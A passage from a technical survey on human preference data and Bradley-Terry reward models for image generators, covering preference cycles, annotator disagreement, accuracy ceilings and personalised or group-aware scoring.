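| Ranking part | 0.924 | 0.924 | 1.848 |
| Cyclic part | 0.462 | 0.462 | −0.462 |
| Three judges: log-odds | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| Ranking part | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclic part | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

In the first case people agree on the order A, B, C, but A's lead over C is smaller than the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The cyclic part measures this shortfall. Singh and Davidov show that when three images are evenly spaced, as they are here, strong transitivity holds as long as a single step of the ranking part is at least twice the cyclic part. In the first case it is exactly twice. A cycle appears only when the cyclic part is more than twice the step, so a table can depart a long way from the Bradley-Terry model and still rank the images consistently.

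Fitting the Bradley-Terry model does not exactly recover the ranking part. Okahara and colleagues point out that with win-or-lose data, the fitted scores also absorb some of the cyclic structure, even if every pair gets the same number of votes. In the first case, the best-fitting lead of A over B is 0.97 instead of 0.924. This error is small, but it grows with the cyclic part.

Twenty images make 190 pairs. The ranking part of the split accounts for 19 independent numbers and the cyclic part for the other 171, so people's choices could fail to fit on one scale in 171 separate ways.

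### An experiment with paintings and faces

In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) tested the model on 20 abstract paintings, five each by Jean Dubuffet, André Masson, Robert Motherwell and John Wells. They recruited 145 people online, and each person saw all 190 pairs in random order and clicked the painting they liked better. Participants also rated every painting from −10 to 10, once before the comparisons and once after.

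The researchers first counted each person's circular triads, or cycles of three. Twenty paintings form 1,140 sets of three, of which at most 330 can be circular at once. Random clicking gives 285 on average. The researchers excluded one participant, who had 279. The average was 39, so people were much more consistent than chance but not perfectly consistent. Since each person saw each pair only once, a circular triad could reflect a real cycle in that person's preferences or a careless click.

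Next they pooled the remaining 144 people's choices. Only two of the 1,140 sets violated weak transitivity, 12 violated moderate transitivity, and 206, or 18%, violated strong transitivity. Chance alone should produce small violations of the strong condition when paintings are almost equally preferred. The test did not reject the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.63). Its statistic was 164.4, and the expected value is about 171 if the model is true.

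The best-liked painting had a strength 16.6 times that of the least-liked. This ratio gives the odds of someone choosing the first painting over the second. It predicts that 94% of people will choose the first, and 137 of the 144 (95%) did. Kattner and Gast interpret the ratio as liking the painting more than 16 times as much, but the votes don't measure how much more people liked it.

The ratings give better evidence that the scores track liking. Average ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of strength, which is the score that a reward model outputs. The scores explained 89% of the variation in the first ratings and 97% in the second. The average rating also rose from −0.32 before the comparisons to 0.56 after, possibly because people had grown used to the paintings. The votes could not have shown this rise because the scores have no fixed zero point.

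In the second experiment, 196 people (after one exclusion) judged photographs of ten young women and ten young men with neutral expressions. Each person's choices contained 53 circular triads on average. The pooled choices violated transitivity about as rarely as those for the paintings, again with only two violations of weak transitivity, but the test rejected the Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.003). The majority choices therefore gave an almost perfect ranking, but the sizes of those majorities did not fit a single scale.

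Kattner and Gast found two ways to repair the fit. One was Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model, in which only the features that two options don't share affect the choice. Suppose two faces have weights of 2 and 1, and being a woman's face adds 3. If both show women, the added weight cancels out and the first wins 67% of the time. If only the first shows a woman, it wins 83% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would have to include the 3 in the strength of every woman's face, so for two women it would predict odds of 5 to 4, or a 56% chance that the first wins. Adding this one feature reduced the statistic from 225 to 197 (p = 0.08).

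The other repair was to fit the Bradley-Terry model to women's and men's choices separately. The model then passed for both groups, with p = 0.70 each time. A mixture of two groups that each follow the model usually doesn't follow it. If half of a crowd gives A a lead of 3 over B and B a lead of 3 over C, while the other half sees no difference, the pooled votes are 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 75% for A over C. From the first two figures, the model would predict 88% for A over C. Smaller groups also make misfit harder to detect, and the group sizes are unclear because the paper reports 155 women and 80 men in a sample of 197.

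Individuals seem similarly consistent when they judge ordinary photographs. Pfefferle and colleagues showed people all 21 pairs of seven photographs and asked which evoked more positive feelings. When the photographs ranged from a lake to a boy with a gun, the rate of intransitive choices was 2.8% in a first group of 25 people and zero in a second group of 16. For a set with a narrower range, including flowers, food and a sunset, the rate was 4.4% among 48 people. Pictures of similar appeal produce more intransitive choices, and a generator's outputs for a single prompt are often very similar.

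### How much a good fit proves

A test can miss a real violation, so failing to reject transitivity is not evidence that it holds. Toyoda makes this point in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) and therefore reverses the hypotheses, so that the data must rule out a violation before anyone can claim an order. This standard is demanding because a single cycle among the observed majorities sets his statistic to zero. Neither the paintings nor the faces would pass, although their few violations may well be due to chance.

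Whether cycles are detected also depends on the test. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built in two cycles. The classical test, which counts circular triads, detected the cycles in 8% of runs, barely above the 5% false alarm rate it allows. A test based on the whole cyclic part of the data detected them in 82%. The simulated comparisons were numerical, and Singh and Davidov say an equally good test for simple votes has yet to be developed.

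Kattner and Gast's test did use the whole table, but it treated all 27,360 votes on the paintings as independent, even though each person had cast 190 of them. The votes were far from independent. If every participant had chosen at random, with probabilities matching the pooled percentages in the published table, the average person would have produced about 214 circular triads instead of 39. Most of the apparent randomness in the pooled votes was therefore disagreement between people with fairly stable preferences.

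This makes the test too lenient. Suppose everyone in a crowd has a fixed ranking of three images, and all six rankings are equally common. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, with equal scores for the images. Suppose also that each person gets a point for every vote that agrees with the circle "A over B, B over C, C over A" and loses a point for every vote against it. If the votes were independent coin flips, a person's total would be 3 or −3 a quarter of the time and 1 or −1 otherwise, so its square would average 3. With a fixed ranking, the total is always 1 or −1, so its square is always 1. The test statistic is built from these totals, so on average it is a third of what it would be if the votes were independent.

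The same reasoning, applied to 39 triads instead of 214, suggests a statistic of very roughly 90 for the paintings if the model were exactly true. The observed 164 therefore probably includes a real departure from the model, despite the p-value of 0.63. The departure is small, since the fitted percentage for a typical pair differs from the observed one by only about 3.5 points, partly by chance. For most practical purposes, one scale described this crowd's choices among these paintings well. The rejection for faces is more secure, because the test rejects the model too rarely. The good fits for men and women separately call for the same caution as the fit for the paintings.

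### Cycles among generated images

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, report a cycle in public arena votes on eight image generators. Generator B beats D in 52% of votes, D beats C in 52%, and C beats B in 51%. The researchers count this cycle as a violation of weak transitivity and describe such violations as common in real data. They compare whole generators, so each percentage averages over many prompts and images.

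With margins this small, B, C and D may be tied. A 52% share is two standard errors from an even split only when a pair has about 2,500 votes, and the paper gives no significance test for the cycle. The rest of the table fits one scale fairly well. The leading generator beats B in 62% of votes, and B beats the weakest in 67%. Given those figures, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the leader will beat the weakest in 77% of votes, and the actual figure is 74%. Gharat and colleagues found one generator that beat every other, both in these votes and in a second set of text-to-image votes.

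None of this reveals much about single images, and the large preference datasets can hardly provide the missing evidence. Comparisons can reveal a cycle only if they form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Singh and Davidov show that without loops their test statistic is always zero, because some set of scores fits the results perfectly.

Pick-a-Pic's votes cannot show whether a user's preferences within a session are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The app replaces the rejected image after each vote, so a new image is never compared with one already rejected, and the comparisons cannot form a loop. HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB do contain loops, but these come from rankings and so are always consistent.

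A dataset whose pairs form loops also needs many votes per pair to reveal cyclic preferences. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes 918,315 pairs drawn from 607,541 images, so each image appears in about three pairs. With roughly nine images and 14 pairs per prompt, some pairs probably form triangles. But only three annotators judged each pair, and three random votes would split 2 to 1 three times out of four. Even the strong cycle of the three judges would need about 36 votes per pair to put each majority two standard errors from an even split. Researchers could still count the cycles across all 66,389 prompts and compare the total with what chance would produce.

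Filtering makes cycles even harder to find. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues collected enough judgements per pair to help detect cycles, but they kept only pairs on which the annotators clearly agreed. This removed the pairs on which annotators were closely divided, where cycles are most likely. The rarity of cycles in preference data for generated images is therefore weak evidence that they are rare in people's preferences.

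A direct experiment would not be difficult. It could copy Kattner and Gast's design with 20 images for one prompt, and have each person judge every pair more than once to distinguish stable cycles in their preferences from occasional mistakes.

### Models that allow cycles

One way to allow cycles is to give each image more than one number. Makhijani and Ugander describe the Blade-Chest model, which adds to the ordinary score two lists of numbers, originally thought of as a player's attack and weak points. With one number in each list, x and y, the log-odds that A beats B are

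s(A) − s(B) + x(A) y(B) − y(A) x(B)

If x and y are zero for every image, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If the scores s are equal, and x and y place three images at equal distances around a circle centred on zero, each image beats the next one around the circle. With a circle of the right size, the formula reproduces the three judges' 67% exactly. General preference models for language models use the same construction with longer lists of numbers, which a network computes from each answer.

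Makhijani and Ugander's model formalises choosing by counting criteria. Each item has an odd number of attributes, each comparison adds noise to all of them, and the item that wins on more attributes wins overall. Three attributes are enough to match any set of pairwise win percentages among three items.

A judge that takes the prompt and both images as input and chooses between them is even more flexible, because its choices on different pairs don't have to be consistent with one another. It can also compare details directly, for instance by checking which image spells a sign correctly.

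In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use such a judge to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The generator makes eight images for each prompt, the judge compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The usual method scores each image separately and divides the differences by the spread of the eight scores. When the images are almost equally good, the spread is tiny, so the division turns trivial differences into large rewards. Wang and colleagues used win rates to avoid this effect, not to deal with cycles.

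On their own benchmark of how accurately images follow prompts, the original generator scored 61.3. Training with separate scores from a model called UnifiedReward raised this to 63.6, and training with win rates raised it to 69.5. Win rates improved most on separate scores in rendering text, from 34.4 to 47.1, and in prompts that require logical reasoning, from 32.1 to 44.1. PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training, also rated the images from the win-rate method highest.

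These gains are substantial, but the experiment doesn't show that they come from comparing images in pairs. The pairwise judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a different model from the one that gave separate scores, and may be a better judge. A fair comparison would turn the same judge's preferences into single scores and train with those. Other AI models also did all the scoring, so the results don't show how often people would prefer the new images.

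Pref-GRPO reduces the judge's pairwise choices to one win rate per image, which removes any cycle among them. Suppose that in a group of eight images, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all three do equally well against the other five, they have the same win rate and receive the same reward. Win rates also don't show how much better one image is than another. When the judge puts all eight in a strict order, the rewards run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, whether the images are nearly identical or range from excellent to unusable.

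Nash-style training, developed for language models, preserves the cycle in the three judges' preferences. It treats training as a game between two generators, and the goal is a generator whose outputs win at least half of the comparisons against any rival. A generator that always produced A would lose to one that always produced C in two votes out of three. Only a generator that produced A, B and C equally often would meet the goal. A Bradley-Terry reward gives the three images equal scores, so a generator that made only A would score as well as one that made all three. If one image beats every other, Nash-style training leads to a generator that produces only that image. In the earlier example with majorities of 55%, 55% and 90%, that image would be A, whereas the fitted Bradley-Terry scores favour B.

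### What a single score makes possible

Without a score for each image, selection is harder in practice. To choose the best of 100 images, a reward model makes 100 evaluations, but a judge would need 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair. A knockout tournament needs only 99, though if there is a cycle among the best images, the winner depends on how the images are paired. Comparing all pairs is infeasible for filtering an archive of a million images.

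Scores can also be used to predict choices between images that nobody has compared. Makhijani and Ugander note that a model with a separate probability for every pair and no assumption of transitivity cannot predict choices on an unseen pair. A judge network can do so from the images' features, but it has to learn from data how choices on different pairs relate, while the Bradley-Terry model assumes this relationship from the start.

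Models that allow cycles are also harder to fit. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is a concave function of the images' scores, which means it has no false peaks, so a procedure that keeps improving the fit will approach the best one. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model that allows cycles can have a concave log-likelihood. Losing this guarantee matters most for leaderboards, which estimate a score for each competitor directly. A neural reward model has no such guarantee for its weights, even when it is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

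Finally, an image's win rate depends on which images it is compared with. The same image may win 90% of its comparisons in a weak batch and 20% in a strong one, so developers need a common set of comparison images before they can compare win rates from different batches or average them into a benchmark.

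## Disagreement between annotators

Even if each person's preferences fit on one scale, a pooled score has to represent many people, who often choose differently. They may disagree because some of them click without looking properly, or because someone who finds two images almost equally good could choose either one on a given day. Two attentive people may also have different tastes, in which case they will still disagree after a second look.

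The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement between annotators as noise around a single score difference, whether it comes from carelessness, indecision or different tastes. Averaging works well for carelessness and indecision because random errors cancel out, but when two groups have opposite tastes, it gives a score that describes neither group's preferences.

### Why people need to judge the same images twice

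If 70% of annotators choose image A over image B, they may have fixed but different tastes, or each may waver between the two images. They may also all prefer A but click at random 60% of the time. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one vote per person.

Asking annotators to judge the same pairs again a week later helps separate fixed differences in taste from carelessness or wavering. People with fixed tastes repeat every choice, while careless or wavering people repeat only 58% of theirs. Separating carelessness from wavering requires more pairs, including some in which one image is obviously better, because a careless annotator makes mistakes on those too.

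Image preference datasets usually collect votes from several people rather than repeated votes from the same person. Ten annotators ranked each group of images in the HPDv2 test set, and 9 to 19 judged each pair that Ma and colleagues sent out for HPDv3. These votes measure how much annotators disagree with one another, but not how consistent each annotator is. Response times are only weak evidence of consistency, because a quick click can mean either inattention or an easy choice. In one example that Ma and colleagues publish, nine annotators took between 1.3 and 22.8 seconds to judge the same pair.

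### Shared and private taste

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 photographs of men's faces from 1 to 7, then rate them all again a week later. About half the women rated by their own taste, and the rest guessed what other people would like.

The second round makes it possible to split the variation in the ratings into parts. If everyone rates a painting highly, that is shared taste. If one woman rates it well above what its average and her own general generosity would predict, and does so again a week later, that is private taste. Whatever fails to repeat counts as error, which includes wavering and carelessness. For the women who followed their own taste, the parts were:

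| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between images (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| One person's liking for particular images (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people giving higher ratings overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between the two sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Setting error aside, private taste made up about 75% of taste in abstract art and 40% in faces. The shares are 79% and 44% if we count a rater's generosity as private taste, and 74% and 36% if we assume generous raters just use the scale differently. The lower figures apply to votes, because a person's generosity cancels out when they choose between two images.

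The average rating of each painting was still very reliable, because averaging over nearly 50 people removes most of the individual differences. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent such averages are, was 0.92 out of a possible 1, although any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. A pooled score can be just as reliable and still predict any one person's preferences poorly.

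Asking people to set their own taste aside had a modest effect. Among women who guessed what others would like, the private share was 68% for paintings and 27% for faces, compared with 74% and 36% among those who rated their own liking. For faces, the average guesses matched the other group's average liking almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but the match was weaker for paintings (0.64). HPDv2's instructions ask annotators to consider both universal and personal appeal, but people may have only a rough idea of what is universally appealing in unconventional images.

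Private taste also matters more when the images are alike, so Leder and colleagues chose paintings and faces that varied widely in appeal. Images that one generator makes for the same prompt vary much less. The participants were young women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, and the study gives no margins of error for the shares.

Later work also found little agreement about abstract art. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) asked 50 art history students and 50 psychology students to rate works by Kandinsky, Miró and Winter twice on 14 scales. The students agreed on whether a work was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but not on the other 11 scales. Agreement was especially low on liking, and training in art made no significant difference. The study used only three whole artworks, which the researchers chose to be fairly similar, so it probably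 understates agreement about art in general.

People also disagree more about some images than others. In *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024) assembled two sets of four ordinary pictures with almost the same average beauty, between 3.5 and 4 out of 7. Ratings clustered around the middle for the first set (a bookshop, reeds, a farm and a house) but piled up at both ends for the second (a bull terrier, tacos, an abstract painting and a coral reef). A model with two overlapping groups of raters fitted the second set better than a model with one group, except for the coral reef, which fitted either model. Each picture had only 25 raters, but the difference in spread appeared again with about 50 new participants. These participants could estimate their own average rating for a set, but not how much their ratings varied. Developers are therefore unlikely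 to spot divisive images by looking at them.

### Agreement rates in the image datasets

The published rates for image preference datasets are calculated differently, so they can't be ranked. The table lists them alongside the accuracy of reward models on the same datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement between people | Method | Accuracy of reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 65.3% between annotators, 71.2% between researchers | Compares two people's choices on 778 pairs from 40 prompts | ImageReward 65.1%, HPSv3 66.8%, on a separate set of prompts |
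| HPDv2 | 78.1% between two annotators, 85.0% between one annotator and the averaged ranking | Uses 400 groups of 9 or 10 images, each ranked by ten people | HPSv2 83.3%, HPSv3 85.4% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 68.0% between outside judges and the user who wrote the prompt | Uses 500 pairs and gives half a point if only one side calls a tie | PickScore 70.5%, HPSv3 72.8% |
| HPDv3 | 76.5% "convergence" | Averages the agreement among a pair's annotators | HPSv3 76.9% |

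Ma and colleagues report 76.5% "convergence" among HPDv3's annotators and 59.9% among HPDv2's, so by this measure HPDv3's annotators agreed more. The HPDv2 paper reports 78.1% for its own annotators, but it uses a different measure, so that figure can't be compared with HPDv3's 76.5%.

The choice of images affects agreement at least as much as the choice of people. In HPDv2, Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator. The rate fell to 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0, almost exactly the rate in ImageRewardDB, where all the images come from Stable Diffusion. Much of the gap between the two datasets may therefore come from HPDv2's easy pairs. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) reports a similar rate for video, with 66.9% average agreement among seven annotators comparing six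 recent generators.

Xu and colleagues report that a single ImageRewardDB annotator matched the annotators' majority choice only 53.9% of the time. This figure is hard to explain, because a person drawn from a crowd should match its majority at least as often as they match another individual, and pairs of annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. The sample was small and the calculation may have included ties, so the figure is best left out of comparisons.

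In Pick-a-Pic, the outside judges were again friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% superhuman, by which they mean better than a person without that knowledge. With 500 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so PickScore's 2.5-point lead over the judges could be partly luck. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this test, not 50%, because of the credit for ties.

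### In what sense agreement limits accuracy

A model that doesn't know who is voting can do no better than predict the more popular image every time. If a share p of people choose that image, then

best possible accuracy on single votes = p

agreement between two random people = p² + (1 − p)²

When annotators split 70–30 between two images, the best possible model predicts a vote correctly 70% of the time, but two annotators agree only 58% of the time. People who use their own preference to predict someone else's do worse than the model because they sometimes choose the less popular image, either from unusual taste or a lapse in attention. A reward model learns from many annotators, whose quirks largely cancel out, so it can predict votes better than individual annotators can without detecting anything in the images that they miss.

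The agreement rate gives only a range for the ceiling on accuracy, because people split more evenly on some pairs than on others. If two people agree at an average rate a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. The low end applies if each pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the high end if every pair splits in the same proportion. ImageRewardDB's agreement rate of 65.3% puts the ceiling between 65% and 78%, so ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% could be close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it. HPSv3 and other models have since improved on that accuracy by a point or two.

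For HPDv2, the range is 78% to 87%. A direct estimate is 85.0%, the rate at which one annotator agrees with the averaged ranking, because a model that always reproduced that ranking would match annotators equally often. If the test labels are single votes, HPSv3's 85.4% would leave almost no room for improvement. If the labels are the averaged ranking, a perfect model would score 100%, and disagreement explains much less of the remaining error.

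Knowing the voter raises the ceiling. The variance components from Leder and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much, assuming normally distributed ratings and people who choose whichever of two random images they would have rated higher at that moment:

| | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choose the same image | 56% | 67% |
| A perfect pooled score predicts a person's choice | 64% | 75% |
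| A person repeats their own choice a week later | 76% | 79% |
| A perfect personal score predicts that person's choice | 83% | 85% |

For abstract paintings, a perfect pooled score would achieve less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. Reward models score many images that are less divisive than abstract art, so their shortfall may be smaller.

### How pooling hides a split crowd

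Suppose 60% of people choose image X over image Y nine times in ten, and the other 40% choose Y nine times in ten. X then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the votes. The Bradley-Terry model gives X a score 0.32 higher than Y's, which is the natural logarithm of 58/42.

X would have the same lead as in the split crowd if everyone had the same faint preference and chose X 58% of the time, or if everyone preferred X but clicked at random on 84% of their votes. If a developer always shows X, people with the faint preference lose almost nothing, but two people in five in the split crowd get an image they would nearly always reject. Asking each person twice would again expose the difference, since members of the split crowd repeat their choice 82% of the time and those with a faint preference only 51%.

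The pooled lead also differs from the average of the annotators' individual leads. Based on each group's own votes, the majority would give X a lead of 2.20 and the minority would give Y the same lead. Averaging these leads, weighted by group size, puts X ahead by 0.44, while pooling the votes puts X ahead by 0.32. The results differ because log-odds are not a linear function of vote shares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the pooled scores rank items by Borda count, the average probability that a random person prefers the item to another item from the set. The name comes from an election method in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate earns points for every rival ranked below them. When every pair of images is compared equally often, ranking by Borda count is the same as ranking by total wins.

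Suppose 60% of people rank three images X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others in 60% of votes, for a Borda count of 0.6. Y gets 40% against X and 100% against Z, for a count of 0.7, so Y ranks first even though a majority prefers X to Y. Whether that is a good result depends on the purpose. It suits a developer who wants to avoid bad reactions, because nobody ranks Y last. But X would win if Z were not in the set, so the ranking of two images in a contested style can change with the other images in the dataset.

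### Whether the votes can reveal the groups

Anonymous votes on pairs of images may not be enough to identify groups of annotators with different preferences. Suppose half of a crowd ranks three images A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly in a crowd where all six possible rankings are equally common, so we can't distinguish the two crowds, however many single votes we collect.

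*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a general result of this kind from Qin and colleagues: when annotators vary and make only pairwise choices, the distribution of their preferences cannot be identified, and rankings of at least three answers are necessary. In the example, rankings would distinguish the crowds because everyone in the first crowd ranks B in the middle.

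Training breaks the rankings in HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB into separate pairs, which discards this information. Pick-a-Pic's user codes link votes by the same person, and these linked votes can serve a similar purpose, so the dataset is more useful here than it would be with the votes alone. When researchers already know a relevant trait of the annotators, they can also fit a separate model to each group, as Kattner and Gast did for men's and women's choices between faces.

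### Giving unreliable annotators less weight

The most developed remedy deals with carelessness. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each annotator a reliability q between 0 and 1. With probability q, the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise they flip a coin:

P(A over B) = q × w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) + (1 − q) / 2

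If A is four times as strong as B, an annotator with q = 0.5 chooses A 65% of the time instead of 80%. The fitting procedure starts from rough estimates and calculates the probability that each vote is a real judgement. For this annotator, that probability is 62% for a vote for A and 29% for a vote for B. The procedure then re-estimates the strengths, weighting each vote by its probability, and re-estimates each annotator's reliability from the weights of their votes. It repeats these calculations until the estimates settle.

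The researchers tested this on votes about 28 image-compression methods. They resampled the annotators 10,000 times and counted how often the fitted scores put the official winner first. With annotators who had not passed checks of their eyesight and screens, their method ranked the winner first 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a Bradley-Terry model without reliabilities. With screened annotators, both did so at least about 99% of the time. The rest of the ranking hardly changed in either case. Two of the three researchers worked for the company that funded the study, and that company sells rankings and ratings of annotators based on such models.

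The method needs many annotators and many votes from each, because a few votes can't show who is reliable. A larger problem for aesthetics is that the only kind of disagreement it allows for is random guessing. In the example with X and Y, if each person votes many times, the best fit treats the 40% who prefer Y as guessing. X's lead then rises from 0.32 to at least 2.20, as if the minority had not voted. This may be acceptable for compression, where one image is often visibly more damaged than the other, but in matters of taste it gives more weight to people who agree with the majority. Screening annotators by how well they match researchers or artists, as Xu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did, carries the same risk.

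### Scores with a spread, and vote shares

HPSv3 gives each image's score a spread and predicts a vote by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible scores of both images. A large spread therefore pulls the prediction towards 50%. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without the spread. Adding it required no extra data and raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3, from 66.1% to 66.8% on ImageRewardDB and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. Accuracy on HPDv2 was almost unchanged. But they had already dropped the HPDv3 pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the model had few examples from which to learn which images are divisive.

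A spread also can't show who disagrees. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that a single distribution of scores blends groups together and hides what each one prefers. Suppose half the users love watercolours and dislike neon colours, and the other half feel the opposite. Both kinds of image then get the same mean and the same wide spread. A generator that offers four images at a time should include some of each, but these scores give no reason to prefer a mixed set to four watercolours.

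Training on vote shares keeps more information about disagreement than training on majority labels. If seven of ten annotators choose an image, training with a label of 0.7 minimizes the loss when that image's score is about 0.85 higher than the other's, while with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Training on all ten votes separately has the same effect as training on their share, so the shares don't need to be computed in advance.

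Evidence from text suggests that shares alone are not enough. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of language model answers, with three to five annotators for each pair. Preferences diverged on more than 30% of pairs. After reading a sample of these, the researchers attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, and relatively few to errors. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so the distinction between errors and other causes rests on the researchers' reading.

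They then checked whether reward models could detect the pairs on which people seriously disagreed. The measure was the probability that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random undisputed one, with 0.5 for guessing. The results on the first dataset were:

| Reward model for text | Accuracy on votes | Detection of disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 |
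| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 |
| Mean and spread, vote shares | 66.4% | 0.62 |

With all votes, the Bradley-Terry model became less confident about both disputed and undisputed pairs. Combining a spread with vote shares worked better, though 0.62 is still far from reliable. This combination would also be useful for flagging disputed image pairs, which a developer could then send to more annotators.

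Such training needs several votes on the same pair. The dataset behind *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* has three votes per pair on each of its four questions, but three people agree unanimously 28% of the time even when the public splits 60–40. Even with ten votes, the estimated vote share for a single pair has an error of about 15 percentage points. A network can average this error out over many similar pairs, but only if the dataset keeps the disputed ones. HPDv3 filtered them out, and so did HPDv3++, by a different method.

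### Scores for groups and for individuals

Minority-aware training gives each group its own score for an image. A developer can then look for images where no alternative scores higher with one group without scoring lower with another, or choose the image whose lowest group score is highest. Suppose a group of 60% scores images X, Y and W at 2.2, 0 and 1.2, and the remaining 40% scores them at 0, 2.2 and 1.2. X has the highest weighted average, at 1.32, but W has the highest minimum score, and both groups like it fairly well.

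Unlike averaging votes, this rule requires comparing scores between groups, which is difficult because the scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 3 to all of the second group's scores would fit its votes equally well, but the first group would then be the worst off with every image, and the rule would choose X. Developers need a common reference, such as each group's score for the original generator's output, and choosing one is partly a judgement about fairness. They also need to know who belongs to which group, or have enough linked votes to work it out. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on rewards for varied users of language models relied on simulated disagreements, whose features and frequencies the researchers had set themselves.

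Personalised reward models fit a separate score to each user. They can learn quickly if there are only a few distinct types of taste. In the crowd that splits over X and Y, a pooled model predicts 58% of votes. A model given one earlier vote from each person can predict the same choice again and be right 82% of the time. Knowing each person's group raises this to 90%. Real tastes vary in many more ways, and a person's vote on a landscape may reveal little about their taste in portraits.

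Among the image datasets, Pick-a-Pic is well suited to modelling individual preferences because it labels each vote with a user code. Its training set averages about 133 pairs per user, but from only eight or nine prompts each. That may be enough to learn that someone likes saturated colours, but it is hardly enough to train a separate network for each user. A practical method therefore starts from a model trained on all users' votes and learns a small adjustment for each person. *Personalize at Test Time* chose the users with the most pairs, which leaves out those who vote rarely. The standard Pick-a-Pic test set has one pair from each of 500 users, so it can show whether personal scores help overall but not which users they help.

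A personal model that reached the limits in the table for faces and paintings would be 10 to 19 points more accurate than a perfect pooled score. This gain is an upper bound because it assumes the model captures everything stable about a person's taste. It also applies to how much people like images, not to prompt adherence or technical quality, on which people probably differ less.

### Whose votes developers collect

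A pooled score depends on how common each taste is among the annotators, and no dataset draws its annotators at random from the public. Wu and colleagues hired 57 people for HPDv2, 32 women and 25 men, at 20 to 25 yuan an hour. Only seven were 35 or older, and none had specialist training in art. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of HPDv3's annotators were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. They consider the annotators' familiarity with current fashion an advantage, and write that the data capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

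Pick-a-Pic has many more voters, but they were self-selected. Kirstain and colleagues recruited them through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so the dataset reflects the preferences of people who enjoyed making AI images in 2023. Some voters could also contribute far more than others, since the limit was initially 1,000 interactions and the researchers raised it from time to time.

A dataset can contain many votes and still represent different tastes poorly. HPDv2 has 798,090 pairs, or about 14,000 for each of the 57 people on the team. Suppose, as before, that 60% of the public prefers the style of image X and 40% prefers that of Y. In a random team of 57 people, the share who prefer X would have a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. About one team in sixteen would have a majority for Y, and a reward model trained on that team's votes would rank Y's style above X's, contrary to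 the public's preference. Collecting ten times as many votes from the same 57 people would not reduce that risk.

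## What a single overall vote mixes together

Votes from a more representative group of annotators still wouldn't show why each person chose an image. The image may match the prompt better, have fewer defects, or be more enjoyable to look at. People also react to what an image shows. They may find a face attractive, prefer dogs to cats, or expect a doctor to be a man.

These reasons can conflict. Suppose someone asks for "a doctor by a river with one boat" and gets these two images:

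| | Image A | Image B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | Two boats | One boat | B |
| Technical quality | One hand has six fingers | No visible defects | B |
| Liking | Warm evening light, balanced composition | Flat light, boat cut off at the edge | A |
| Reaction to the person shown | Looks like the doctor this voter imagined | Doesn't | A |

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* opens with a real example of such a pair. The more attractive image has two boats, but the other matches the prompt better.

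The Bradley-Terry model combines everything into one difference in score. If the light and composition add 1.5 for this voter and the doctor's looks add 0.5, while the extra boat subtracts 1.0 and the hand 0.6, image A leads by 0.4 and has a 60% chance of winning. Two images that differ only slightly in colour could have the same lead. More votes on the pair would give a more precise estimate of the 0.4 but would not show which parts make it up.

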